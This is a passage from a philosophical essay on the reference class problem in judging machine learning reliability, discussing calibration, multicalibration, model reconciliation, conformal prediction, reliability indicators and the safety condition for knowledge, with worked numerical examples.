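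A defender of intended use could say that a general-purpose model has no reliability until somebody specifies a use for it. A company that uses one to read invoices can specify the harness, the wording of the prompts, the kinds of invoice and what counts as a correct reading. It can then test that setup much as the hospitals tested their screening system, and repeat the test when the developer changes the model. This seems to be the best version of the view, and it gives the company a useful number. The view is much less helpful to a person who opens a chat program and asks what year a treaty was signed. Nobody has specified that use, and she could describe it as checking a date, asking about history or asking the model a question. All three descriptions fit, and the model's success rate may differ for each.

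## Satisfying many reference classes at once

The person who asked about the treaty may not have to choose between the three descriptions of her question. If the program gave each answer its own probability of being correct, the average probability could match the success rate for questions about dates, for questions about history and for all questions, even if the three rates differ. This approach starts with a probability for every case and uses the classes to check those probabilities, rather than starting with a class and giving its success rate to every member. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) describe it in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, taking the idea from the statistician Philip Dawid.

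Let q(x) be the system's reported probability that its output on x is correct, as distinct from p(x), the actual chance of success. Let c be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't. The simplest check forms the classes by grouping outputs by their reported probability.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if, for each value v that it reports,

P(c = 1 | q(x) = v) = v.

When a model is calibrated, the outputs to which it assigns 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This reference class has a practical advantage over the earlier ones because a user can identify it from the number on the screen alone. But outputs with the same confidence can also belong to different classes in other respects. In a hypothetical test, a classifier labels 2,000 photographs and reports either 90% or 60% confidence in each label.

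| Reported confidence | Taken | Photographs | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | By day | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| 90% | At night | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 60% | By day | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| 60% | At night | 600 | 300 | 50% |

Of the 1,000 labels given 90% confidence, 900 are right, and of the 1,000 given 60%, 600 are right. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is wrong for all four groups, too low by day and too high at night.

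A system can also be calibrated without distinguishing between cases. For example, a classifier that is right 94% of the time is calibrated if it reports 94% for every label. To compare it with a more informative system, statisticians often use the squared error, or Brier score, which is the average of (q(x) − c)². For the constant report of 94%, this is 0.94 × 0.06² + 0.06 × 0.94² = 0.0564. A system that reported 100% for every correct label and 0% for every wrong one would also be calibrated, but its squared error would be 0.

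Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. The model in the earlier medicines example was right 93% of the time for pharmacists and 79% of the time for patients. If it reported 93% confidence in every answer, it would be calibrated for pharmacists but 14 points overconfident for patients.

Language models can be much further off than that. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard academic questions, appeared in 2025, and the first models tested on it got most of the questions wrong while stating high confidence in their answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes confident errors partly to the way tests are scored. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. The paper suggests stating a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with chance r of being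 right then earns r − (1 − r)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if r is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. This scoring would reward models for abstaining when unsure, but it wouldn't prevent the kind of error in the table.

### Can a deep network find the right class?

The network may already have found a better reference class than anyone could choose by hand. The philosopher Oliver Buchholz argued in 2023 that deep neural networks can sometimes do this. He limited the claim to cases where the aim is an accurate prediction, not a probability.

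His starting point is that choosing a reference class resembles choosing a statistical model. A well-known American court case shows the resemblance. In 1991, officers at New York's JFK Airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin. His sentence depended on how much he had carried on all eight of his known trips, and the estimate for the other seven relied on the amounts found on 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. One could also have used all smugglers at JFK, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. (Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, but nobody wanted the figures for toll collectors.)

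The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed treating each feature, such as nationality or airport, as a variable in a model, and choosing the model with the lowest value of

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and L measures how probable the fitted model makes the data. An extra parameter is worth including only if it raises ln L by more than 1. This penalizes making the class narrower, but the penalty causes trouble when there are more features than cases. If every pixel in a collection of photographs counts as a feature, a model that drops most of them would lose relevant information, while one that keeps them all would traditionally be expected to overfit, matching accidents of the training data and doing badly on new cases.

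Deep networks often avoid this dilemma. As a model gets more parameters, its error on new cases often falls and then rises as it begins to overfit, up to the point of interpolation, where the model fits every training case exactly. If researchers keep adding parameters beyond that point, the error can fall a second time, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Researchers used to expect only the first fall and the rise. The full pattern is known as double descent.

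Extra parameters can be harmless. Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training case has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it exactly, including (1, 1) and (100, −98). For a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.1, the first pair predicts 2.1 and the second predicts −7.8. The usual fitting procedure, started from zero, changes both weights equally here and ends at (1, 1), the smallest pair that fits. Deep networks are much more complicated, but a similar tendency towards simple solutions may partly explain why they do well on new cases.

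Buchholz infers that such a network can find a class that meets all three traditional requirements. The class is narrow because the network uses many features, and well sampled because the dataset is large. It is also homogeneous, in a sense adapted from Salmon, because further fitting could have reduced the error if the network had left out a relevant feature, and the preference for simple solutions removes irrelevant ones.

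Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, reject the idea that an accurate network has found the class that all the relevant features define, because equally accurate networks often disagree about individual cases. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 are an example. If every copy had found that class, it is hard to see why their answers would differ so often.

The step from low training error to homogeneity also looks weak. Once a network fits every training case, no further feature can reduce its training error, however relevant that feature is to new cases. A preference for simplicity doesn't remove every misleading feature either, since surgeons' ink can be the simplest way to recognise a skin lesion in the training data. Buchholz allows that fitting may stop before reaching the lowest error and that tiny changes to an image can fool some networks. His argument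 gives a reason to expect good average accuracy from large networks, but the person with the hammer photograph wants to know which of two equally accurate copies to believe.

Researchers call this situation predictive multiplicity: several models are about equally accurate, and they give different predictions for the same individuals.

### Repairing a model class by class

A stricter standard than calibration takes a long list of reference classes and requires the reported probabilities to be right on average in each. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues introduced it in 2018 under the name multicalibration. In the version that Roth and Tolbert use, q is multicalibrated for a list of classes if every class S on the list satisfies

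|average of q(x) over S − P(c = 1 | x in S)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance such as 0.05. The classes may overlap, as "labelled 'hammer'" and "taken at night" do. They may also mention the reports, as "night photographs given 90%" does, so a long enough list includes the classes that ordinary calibration checks.

If q fails on some class S, a simple repair is to add Δ to every report in S, where Δ is the success rate in S minus the average report in S. In the test of 2,000 photographs, the classifier's average confidence at night was 67.5%, but it was right only 55% of the time, so the repair lowers every night-time report by 12.5 points.

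This always reduces the squared error. Before the repair, the error on one case is e = c − q(x), and afterwards it is e − Δ. The squared error changes from e² to e² − 2eΔ + Δ². Since e averages exactly Δ over S, the average reduction within S is 2Δ² − Δ², or Δ². If S contains a share μ of all cases, the squared error over all cases falls by

μΔ².

Night photographs were 40% of the test, so their repair reduces the squared error by 0.4 × 0.125², or about 0.006. (If a repair pushes a report above 100% or below 0%, moving it back to the limit only reduces the error further.)

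One repair may not be enough. The 200 night photographs that had reports of 90% now have reports of 77.5%, but their success rate is 70%. If that group is on the list, it needs its own repair, which will make the average report for all night photographs slightly wrong again. The number of repairs is limited, because squared error starts at 1 at most, can't fall below 0, and drops by at least με² with each repair to a class with share μ that is off by more than ε. If every class contains at least 5% of the cases and ε is 0.05, there can be at most 1/(0.05 × 0.05²) = 8,000 repairs. A model that starts with a squared error of 0.1 needs at most 800.

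The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so a list can be very long. It also grows as the rarest class gets rarer, however, and this is where the hammer photographed at night causes trouble again. In the developers' earlier test, 97% of "hammer" labels were right, as were 81% of labels on night photographs and 94% of all labels. Two models could match all three figures exactly:

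| Kind of photograph | Number | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, labelled "hammer" | 4 | 90% | 40% |
| Day, labelled "hammer" | 396 | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Night, other label | 496 | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Day, other label | 9,104 | 94.6% | 94.6% |

Three of the four labels in the overlap were right, which doesn't rule out either 90% or 40%. So both models are multicalibrated for every class with enough cases to check, but their estimates for the photograph differ by 50 percentage points. Developers can test multicalibration, unlike Salmon's homogeneity, but it doesn't determine a unique probability for each case.

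### Using two models to correct each other

Roth and Tolbert think this lack of uniqueness matters less for many predictions than for one. They distinguish the individual reference class problem, which concerns a single case, from the reference class problem at scale, which arises when two models match the data on every class checked so far but often give substantially different probabilities. They argue that the models' disagreements can be used to define a new class, on which at least one of the models will fail to match the data.

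For example, two models might each estimate the probability that the classifier's label is right. On 1,000 out of 10,000 photographs, the first model gives 90% and the second gives 70%. The developers then count how many of these 1,000 labels are right. If 720 are, the first model is off by 18 points and the second by 2, so they repair the first. If 800 are right, both are off by 10, and any other number would put one of them off by more.

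In general, the disagreement region contains the cases on which the two models' probabilities differ by more than ε. The developers have to split it into the cases where the first model gives the higher probability and the cases where the second does. Otherwise the differences could cancel out, and both models could have the right average. At least one part contains half the region or more. In that part, the models' averages differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average is more than ε/2 from the actual success rate. The developers repair that model, compare the two again, and repeat this until the models rarely disagree. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein call this procedure Reconcile.

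The repairs have to stop for the same reason as before. If the region contains at least a share ε of all cases, each repair reduces the squared error of one model by at least (ε/2) × (ε/2)² = ε³/8. Neither party has a reason to refuse a repair, since it makes the model more accurate.

In Roth and Tolbert's example, two models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, and the aim is for them to agree within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. The number of rounds grows as E/ε³, where E is the larger starting error. With E = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this is 800. The number of samples grows as √E × ln(1/δ)/ε^3.5, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With δ = 0.05, this is just under 34,000. They note that a modern computer could run the rounds in seconds and that the number of samples doesn't depend on how complex the models are or how much information they use about each case.

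These two figures omit constant factors, so they are rough estimates rather than guarantees. The theorem Roth and colleagues proved in 2022 has explicit constants, and with the same settings it allows up to 25,600 rounds. Its data bound is much more demanding, requiring roughly 900 million samples to guarantee that the models agree on even 90% of cases, partly because it assumes the worst possible starting error.

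In practice the procedure seems far quicker than either calculation suggests. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models for five well-known datasets on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. The models in each pair had similar squared errors, but their predictions differed by more than 20 points on at least 5% of cases. Reconcile always finished within seven rounds, while the theorem allowed between 344 and 5,256. The disagreement nearly always fell to zero on test data that neither the training nor the repairs had used.

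This result is weaker than it sounds, because the setting of 20 points counts two models as agreeing when they give 60% and 75% for the same person. The datasets were also all tables, with no images or text. Behzad and colleagues expect the kind of data not to matter, since the procedure uses only the predictions. It doesn't matter for the theorem, but the number of rounds needed in practice could differ for, say, two language models' confidence in their answers.

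The result is also compatible with the widespread predictive multiplicity that other studies have found, because those studies usually compare models of one restricted kind, such as decision trees of limited depth. A repair can produce a model outside that kind, because it adds a rule such as "if the two original models differ in this direction, add 12 points".

Roth and Tolbert accept that none of this solves the individual reference class problem. The two models in the table of hammers disagree on 4 photographs in 10,000, so Reconcile would stop before making any repairs. Roth and colleagues discuss a person in this position, whom they call Kasey. He is among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models disagree, and they say they can tell him nothing about his true probability. They suggest that a panel of experts could look at such cases, or that whoever makes the decision could use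 the prediction that favours Kasey, which is practical because there are few people like him. This policy is sensible for parole or insurance, but it doesn't help someone with an unusual photograph decide what to believe.

The guarantee also requires that the samples be drawn independently from the distribution in which the models will be used, and that neither model was trained on them. The procedure can't settle a disagreement about which distribution matters. If one developer tests on product pictures and another on building sites, each can correctly repair a model for their own mix of cases and make it worse for the other's.

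### Does agreement make a probability objective?

Someone who accepts those limits might still think agreement is all one can ask of an objective probability. If everyone who looks at the same data has to end up with nearly the same number, the number doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Roth and colleagues claim objectivity "to this extent", but they say their procedure guarantees agreement, not truth.

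They illustrate the difference with rain. In one world, the chance of rain is 1/2 every day. In another, God chose half the days at random before time began, and the chance of rain is 1 on those days and 0 on the others. You can't tell these worlds apart from a record of dates and rainfall. Two forecasters who both give 50% every day agree in either world, but in the second, every probability they give is off by 50 points.

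Two models can also agree while both are wrong. If both give 94% for every photograph, there is no disagreement region and so no repair, even though the labels are much less reliable at night. A third model that uses the time of day would expose the error, so agreement is relative to the models proposed so far. Roth and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping a dataset with each model, so that anyone can challenge the model by naming a class. If the class is large enough and the model's average there is clearly wrong, the developers repair the model. With suitable safeguards, the number of challenges that one dataset can support grows exponentially with its size, but somebody still has to think of the class for each challenge.

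When there are more than two models to reconcile, the result can depend on the order in which they are reconciled. Behzad and colleagues reconciled a group of models for predicting income one after another. The final squared error was 0.155 with one ordering and 0.146 with another. Two teams could therefore start with the same models and data, follow the same procedure and finish with different probabilities. They could then reconcile their results with each other, but the outcome would still depend partly on the order of reconciliation. This seems to me hard to square with the idea that the procedure discovers a probability that already existed.

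The best argument for a unique answer is a theorem that Dawid proved in 1985. It shows that if two forecasters are both calibrated on every class of cases that a computer program could pick out, their forecasts must agree closely on all but finitely many cases. The theorem applies only to an infinite sequence of data, so on any finite record two such forecasters may disagree by any amount.

Outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the endless sequence with limited tests. The method uses the model's probabilities to generate artificial outcomes, as if by tossing biased coins, and checks whether any test from a chosen collection can distinguish them from the real ones. Some tests use only the cases, the outcomes and the model's predictions, while others also have access to the program that makes the predictions. If the model passes, nobody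 using those tests could refute it. In the rain example, though, the forecast of 50% every day passes in both worlds if the date is the only feature of each day that the tests can use.

Reconciled probabilities are better than the ones people started with, and in most cases it then matters little which model is used. A reliabilist could reasonably use the reconciled probabilities to grade beliefs. But their values depend partly on which models, features and classes people considered, and some philosophers think that every probability is relative in this way.

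### Sets of labels with a guaranteed success rate

Vladimir Vovk and several colleagues developed conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of estimating the probability that a particular label is right. The user chooses a success rate in advance, such as 90%, and the set contains the true label at least that often. The set is larger when the classifier's prediction is less certain.

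In its simplest form, the method needs n labelled cases that the developers kept out of training. For each one, they calculate a score that measures how badly the true label fits, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to that label. They then put the scores in order and take as a cut-off the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new photograph, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

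With 999 cases and α = 0.1, k is 900. If the 900th score is 0.85, the set includes every label the classifier gives a probability of at least 15%. If it gives a photograph 70% for "hammer", 20% for "mallet" and 6% for "axe", the set is {hammer, mallet}.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the other 999, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks. So it has at least a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds for any shape of the shared distribution and any quality of classifier, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. Extending the method to new cases from a changed distribution takes further assumptions.

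However, 90% is an average over all cases, so the rate at night can be much lower, as with held-out accuracy. The user may also misread the guarantee when the set contains only one label. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 sets are large and always contain the true label, while the other 500 contain one label each and are right 400 times. The overall rate is 90%, but a set containing only {hammer} belongs to the class that is right 80% of the time.

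Developers can get a guarantee for night photographs by calculating a cut-off from night photographs alone. When classes overlap, as with a night photograph labelled "hammer", they can calculate one set using night photographs and another using photographs labelled "hammer", and return every label in either set. The combined sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time in each class. But this guarantees nothing for the overlap, where developers have only four cases. With n = 4 and α = 0.1, k is 5, and there is no fifth score, so a separate guarantee for the overlap would require a set containing every label.

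The ideal would be a guarantee for each individual input, so that for every x,

P(the set contains the true label | x) ≥ 1 − α.

Vovk showed in 2012 that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution when exact inputs practically never repeat. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, and later Rina Foygel Barber and three colleagues, proved related results. To see why, suppose there is a second world exactly like ours except that photographs almost identical to the hammer photograph show teapots. If the altered region is small enough, the developers' data will almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the method will have the same data and return the same sets in both worlds. In the second world, the set for this photograph has to include "teapot" at least 90% of the time. It therefore has to do so in our world too, and the same is true of every other label. A method can satisfy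 the guarantee by ignoring the photograph and returning all the labels with 90% probability and none of them otherwise.

This impossibility holds only if developers assume nothing about how the labels of similar photographs are related. If they assume that small changes to a photograph rarely change its true label, they can learn about it from similar photographs, but then they need to decide what counts as a small change, as Buijsman did. The impossibility also doesn't apply to an input that recurs often, such as the same question typed by thousands of people, because developers can collect enough data on that input alone.

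Barber and colleagues also examined a compromise in which the sets must contain the true label 90% of the time in every class that makes up at least a share δ of the cases, without the classes being listed beforehand. If δ is 5%, a crude way to achieve this is to run the ordinary method at 99.5% instead of 90% and accept larger sets. The sets then miss the true label at most 0.5% of the time overall, so even if all the misses fall in one class with 5% of the cases, the miss rate there is at most 10%. Barber and colleagues found that, for predictions of a number, no method can in general do much better than this. For a class as rare as night photographs labelled "hammer", with 4 cases in 10,000, the overall rate would have to be 99.996%. The developers would need at least 24,999 labelled cases to calculate a cut-off at all, and the set for the hammer photograph might well include most of the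 classifier's labels.

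## Judging reliability by indicators or by robustness to error

The developers have only four test cases for night photographs labelled "hammer", so they can learn little more by counting successes. But they may know other things about their program, such as how carefully their colleagues checked the code, or whether the program responds to the shape of a tool or to the workbench underneath. Some philosophers think that such facts, and not only the success rate, help determine whether anyone should trust an output.

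### Three groups of indicators

Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if they don't know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its results. Neural networks are opaque even to their developers, who can print out every parameter and still not know why the program chose "hammer".

Computational reliabilism is an attempt to justify a program's outputs without examining its internal workings. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They held that researchers may believe a simulation's results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Similarly, a good espresso is more likely to be followed by another if it came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine produced it by luck.

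In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the view to learned systems. He says people should find out whether a program is reliable by looking for reliability indicators, which he sorts into three groups.

| Group | What it concerns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | How people design, code, run and maintain the program | Accuracy tests, error handling, methods that worked in earlier programs |
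| Computer-based scientific practice | How the program draws on established knowledge | Expert advice, accepted theories about the subject |
| Social construction of reliability | How communities come to accept or reject the program | Clinical trials, replication, scientific debate |

Durán compares this with how scientists come to trust a microscope. They rely on the laws of optics that its makers used, on the skill of the person looking through it, and on other scientists' ability to assess what that person reports. Indicators can also count against a program. Software faults in Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to radiation overdoses. Durán points to its poor testing, cryptic error messages and lack of backup safety mechanisms.

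Durán's main argument that accuracy isn't enough concerns a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang described in 2016. They trained it to distinguish "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces, using more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without criminal convictions. The program scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC, which Durán takes to mean that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly. He still considers it unreliable, because it had no connection to any accepted theory of crime.

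However, AUC is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen photograph from the "criminal" group than to one from the other group, not the share of labels that are correct. How often the label "criminal" is right depends on the cut-off score and, as with the "hammer" labels, on prevalence. About 40% of the photographs were in the "criminal" group, so the label would be right less often in a population with far fewer convictions. A reliabilist can therefore distrust this program's labels without consulting any theory of crime.

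### What the indicators measure

Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time, and adds that people must have designed, coded and maintained it using various indicators. It is unclear whether the indicators are evidence of a high success rate or part of what reliability is.

If they are evidence, we still need to know which outputs have to be mostly true. Durán thinks of reliability as a propensity, and he quotes Alston's phrase "an appropriate range of cases" without saying how to choose the range. He accepts that a program may be reliable in only some places. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs closely matched local doctors' judgments. (Disagreeing with a doctor isn't always a mistake, so this is weaker evidence than a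 count of correct outputs.)

Durán sometimes writes as if indicators themselves confer reliability. But if a program counted as reliable because experts had built it and scientists had debated it, whatever its success rate, the theory would no longer be a form of reliabilism. Careful coding and debate matter to a reliabilist because they make true outputs more likely. So I think it is better to treat the indicators as evidence of reliability.

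Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe computational reliabilism as an "assemblage of epistemic best practices" that no overarching theory ties together. They also worry that it assumes what it is supposed to provide. Experts' trust in a program is a good sign of its reliability if their field already has sound standards for using computer programs, but learned systems are disrupting those standards. Judges, for example, still don't agree on how much to rely on a program's estimate that someone will reoffend.

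Durán leaves open how to weigh indicators against each other, so they don't combine into a probability. Some indicators also need their own reference class. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes complementarity as an indicator. Complementarity usually means that a person and a program do better together than either does alone. A radiologist and a program could meet this standard across all scans but fail it on scans of children.

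Indicators can still help with the hammer photographed at night. Most of them, such as careful coding, apply to the whole program and so support its day and night labels equally. But suppose the developers know that their program uses outlines, and that at night it outputs "hammer" only when an outline is very sharp. They then have reason to expect the label to be right more often than the 81% they measured for all night photographs. Venn's doctor used medical knowledge in the same way when he went by the patient's consumption and ignored his nationality. Such knowledge doesn't produce an exact figure, but it can give a reason to prefer one reference class over another when there are too few cases in the overlap.

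### Rare errors with serious consequences

Humphreys objected in a 2020 lecture that any theory based on success rates fails to account for rare but egregious errors. Suppose a face-recognition program has correctly identified 10,000 suspects and then identifies an innocent person as the culprit. Its success rate is still 99.99%, but Humphreys thinks that one sufficiently serious error can be reason to stop calling a program reliable.

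Such an error could be important for two reasons. It could do so much harm that people should require a higher probability that an output is correct before acting on it, though the harm doesn't change how probable that is. The error could also be a sign that the program doesn't work as people assumed. In that case, the program may be about to fail on a whole class of inputs, and the error's effect on the average so far is a poor guide to how much it matters.

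*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) discusses a rocket failure that fits the second description. About 37 seconds into the first flight of Ariane 5, its guidance software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer. The value exceeded 32,767, the maximum for such an integer, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked. Durán treats this as a statistically insignificant error, but the software's long record of success came mostly from slower flights. The same calculation would have failed on every flight with Ariane 5's trajectory, so that record belonged to the wrong reference class.

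In his reply to Humphreys, Durán first discusses errors that are merely bad luck, such as a random fault in one run of a program. He suggests running the program again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. But if it doesn't recur, that is only weak evidence that it was luck. A language model might recommend a fatal dose in 1% of its answers to some question. A second run would repeat the error only 1% of the time, so the error would usually look like luck. Yet if 100,000 people asked the question, about 1,000 would get the fatal answer. And a classifier that always gives the same file the same label will repeat every error it makes on that file.

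Systematic errors, Durán argues, arise when people have relied on an inadequate, incorrect or missing indicator:

- A face-recognition program may work well until people start wearing masks. Its indicators were adequate only for uncovered faces, so users should suspend their trust while faces are covered, without giving up on the program for good.
- Wu and Zhang relied on accuracy where they needed a theory of crime. People should abandon an indicator if a better one is available and would lead them to stop believing the output.
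- NarxCare, a program that assesses the risk that patients are misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Nobody had thought to check for this. Durán's remedy is to give more weight to social scrutiny, so that doctors compare such serious outputs with the patient's medical history.

This is sensible advice about what to do after an error, but in the first and third cases the remedy works partly by narrowing the reference class, to uncovered faces or to people whose records include only their own prescriptions. One of Durán's indicators includes the condition "no facial occlusion is permissible". If people exclude masked faces only after seeing the program fail on them, they are like Conee and Feldman's theorist, who names the suitable type of horse after the race. Scrutiny may uncover some of these classes sooner, and Durán doubts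 that his conditions cover every serious error.

### Neither instrument nor expert

Scientists often rely on devices and people whose workings they can't fully check. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the justification for this reliance doesn't extend to deep learning models (neural networks with many layers). He thinks test results aren't enough to justify relying on these models, partly because of underspecification and partly because cases that are individually rare can be common in total. A test may include many such cases and still miss most kinds of them.

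Some instruments rely on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation sets off a cascade of electrons in a gas, which produces a detectable charge. People can trust such a process before they understand it, as seventeenth-century astronomers trusted telescopes without a good theory of refraction. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, rely on theory. Scientists know which principles the calculation uses and when those principles apply. Duede argues that a deep learning model is neither kind of instrument. It is a mathematical function, so its reliability doesn't come from a physical process like the Geiger counter's, and nobody knows what general principles it follows, if any.

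Experts are different again, because they can give reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem without following its proof, but this is reasonable only because somebody has checked the proof. Duede says that even if a deep learning model has reasons, nobody can check them. Some methods estimate how the model's output would change if parts of the input changed, but he doesn't think this amounts to learning its reasons. He still believes scientists can be justified in relying on these models, and he hopes experiments on the models themselves will help provide a new kind of justification.

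The distinction between models and physical instruments seems less sharp to me than Duede suggests. A classifier connected to a camera responds to a hammer through a physical process, and a digital thermometer also calculates its reading. But his comparison helps explain why reference classes are harder to choose for learned systems. The maker of a Geiger counter knows from physics that the voltage matters and the day of the week doesn't. Early astronomers lacked such a theory, but they could expect a lens to behave similarly on similar nights. The developers of a classifier have less basis for such an expectation, because a tiny change to an image can sometimes change its label.

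### Knowledge and a chest X-ray

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, accepts that a high success rate can justify a belief, but he thinks people should trust an output, by accepting it without further inquiry or acting on it, only if they are in a position to know that it is correct. A belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. If a clock stopped at 8:14 and someone happens to look at it at 8:14, she gets the right time by luck. Similarly, if the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of a city's buses, a court can't know from that figure alone that one of its buses caused a crash, even if one did.

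Vandenburgh's claim that action requires knowledge is debatable. People reasonably carry umbrellas when there is a 40% chance of rain, and for such decisions they need a good estimate of the probability. The claim is more plausible when someone intends to stop checking the output and believe it.

His main example is a program for detecting Covid-19, based on work by DeGrave and colleagues in 2021. A hospital trains it on chest X-rays from two sources, one for patients with Covid and another for patients without it. Images from one source tend to have more space above the patients' shoulders. The program learns to use this difference and does extremely well on held-out images, which come from the same two sources, but less well on X-rays from elsewhere.

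Suppose the program correctly says "Covid" about a patient, but partly because of how she was standing. To explain what is wrong with relying on this output, Vandenburgh uses safety, the condition that a belief could not easily have been false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, the leading defenders of safety agree that knowledge requires it but disagree about how to define it. On a common definition, a belief is safe if it is true in every nearby possible world in which the person still holds it. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. For a belief taken from a program, the relevant worlds are the nearby ones in which the program gives the same output. Safety therefore ignores the Covid patients whom the program misses, as precision does.

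The patient could easily have stood in the same place with healthy lungs. If the program would still have output "Covid", the belief is unsafe. DeGrave and colleagues tested something similar by generating images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' X-rays, and the program did worse on them. The program could still have a high success rate in a particular hospital if patients' position there happened to correlate with the disease.

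A program may respond to an irrelevant feature and still be safe. In a simple example of Vandenburgh's, x and y can each be 0 or 1, and a program has to report x. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, depending on y. So y affects the calculation but never the answer. An explanation of the program might highlight y, and a user would be wrong to reject the output for that reason.

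### Which cases are nearby

To apply safety to a program, we need to know which worlds are nearby. One could measure the distance between two images by averaging the differences between their pixels, and similarity-based ranges like Buijsman's also use a distance between inputs. Vandenburgh gives two reasons why pixel distance isn't the closeness that safety requires. First, if a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, the world would have been almost the same, but a large share of the pixels could have changed. (Shifting a picture of black and white stripes sideways by one stripe changes every pixel as much as possible.) Second, a hacker could replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's. The pixel distance between the two images would be zero, but that world is very different from one in which the patient is ill and nobody has touched the records.

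Vandenburgh suggests a different test, using a hospital where SARS is common. Suppose a program says "Covid" for every patient with Covid or SARS and for nobody else. Hospital A has 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, while Hospital B has 100 and 50. The probability that a patient has SARS, given the output "Covid", is 1/101 (about 1%) in A and 50/150 (33%) in B. On his suggestion, a possibility is nearby if its probability passes some threshold t:

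P(SARS | output is "Covid", local mix of patients) > t.

If t is 5%, SARS is a nearby possibility only in B. A correct diagnosis of Covid is then safe in A and unsafe in B, although the program and the patient's lungs may be identical in both.

This also explains why Vandenburgh doesn't require programs to withstand every attack. Researchers have changed a classifier's label by altering a single pixel, but people can also be fooled, for example by mules painted as zebras. We can still know we are looking at zebras in a zoo where nobody does this. Similarly, how much an attack matters depends on how likely it is where people use the program, so a hospital could protect its records instead of making the program immune to tampering. But on a website full of fabricated photographs, people can't know that a photograph is genuine without further evidence.

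The threshold makes "nearby" more definite, but applying it requires a reference class, because the "local" patients could be everyone in the hospital or everyone on one ward. If all of Hospital B's SARS patients are in its clinic for travellers, a correct Covid diagnosis in the maternity ward is safe relative to the ward but unsafe relative to the hospital.

The result also depends on how we divide up the possible errors. Suppose the 50 SARS patients in Hospital B have ten variants of the virus, with five patients for each. The probability of any one variant is 5/150, or 3.3%, so none of them passes the 5% threshold. If we count the variants separately, every correct Covid diagnosis becomes safe, even though a third of the program's "Covid" outputs are still wrong. We can avoid this by adding all the errors together and requiring that

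P(output is wrong | output is "Covid", local mix of patients) ≤ t.

But then an output is safe if it is correct and the program's local precision is at least 95%. This is process reliabilism with a high standard, a local reference class, and the added requirement that the belief be true.

In *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, Vandenburgh offers another way to group errors, defending a version of safety on which causal relationships determine which errors are relevant. If all ten variants affect the lungs in the same way, that might be a reason to count them as one possibility. But choosing a causal model can be difficult too. Researchers testing whether a program recognises gulls by the water behind them may treat the bird and the background as separate causes of the image, although gulls do tend to live near water.

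One could also reject probability thresholds altogether. Williamson (2009) describes safety as "modal, not probabilistic, in structure". The difference matters when someone combines many beliefs. If 100 independent beliefs each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. But if each belief is true in every nearby world, so is the claim that they are all true. On this view, judging whether a belief is safe doesn't require counting cases, though someone must still decide which worlds are nearby. *Safety's coordination problems* mentions choosing cases by how normal they are instead, which would bring back the question of what is normal for a learned system.

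Even with an agreed list of nearby worlds, safety doesn't give the probability that an output is correct. In Hospital A, using the 5% threshold, 100 of the "Covid" outputs are safe and the one for the SARS patient is false. A doctor who sees only "Covid" can't tell whether the output is safe or false, so she still needs the 99% figure.

### Accuracy and moral justification

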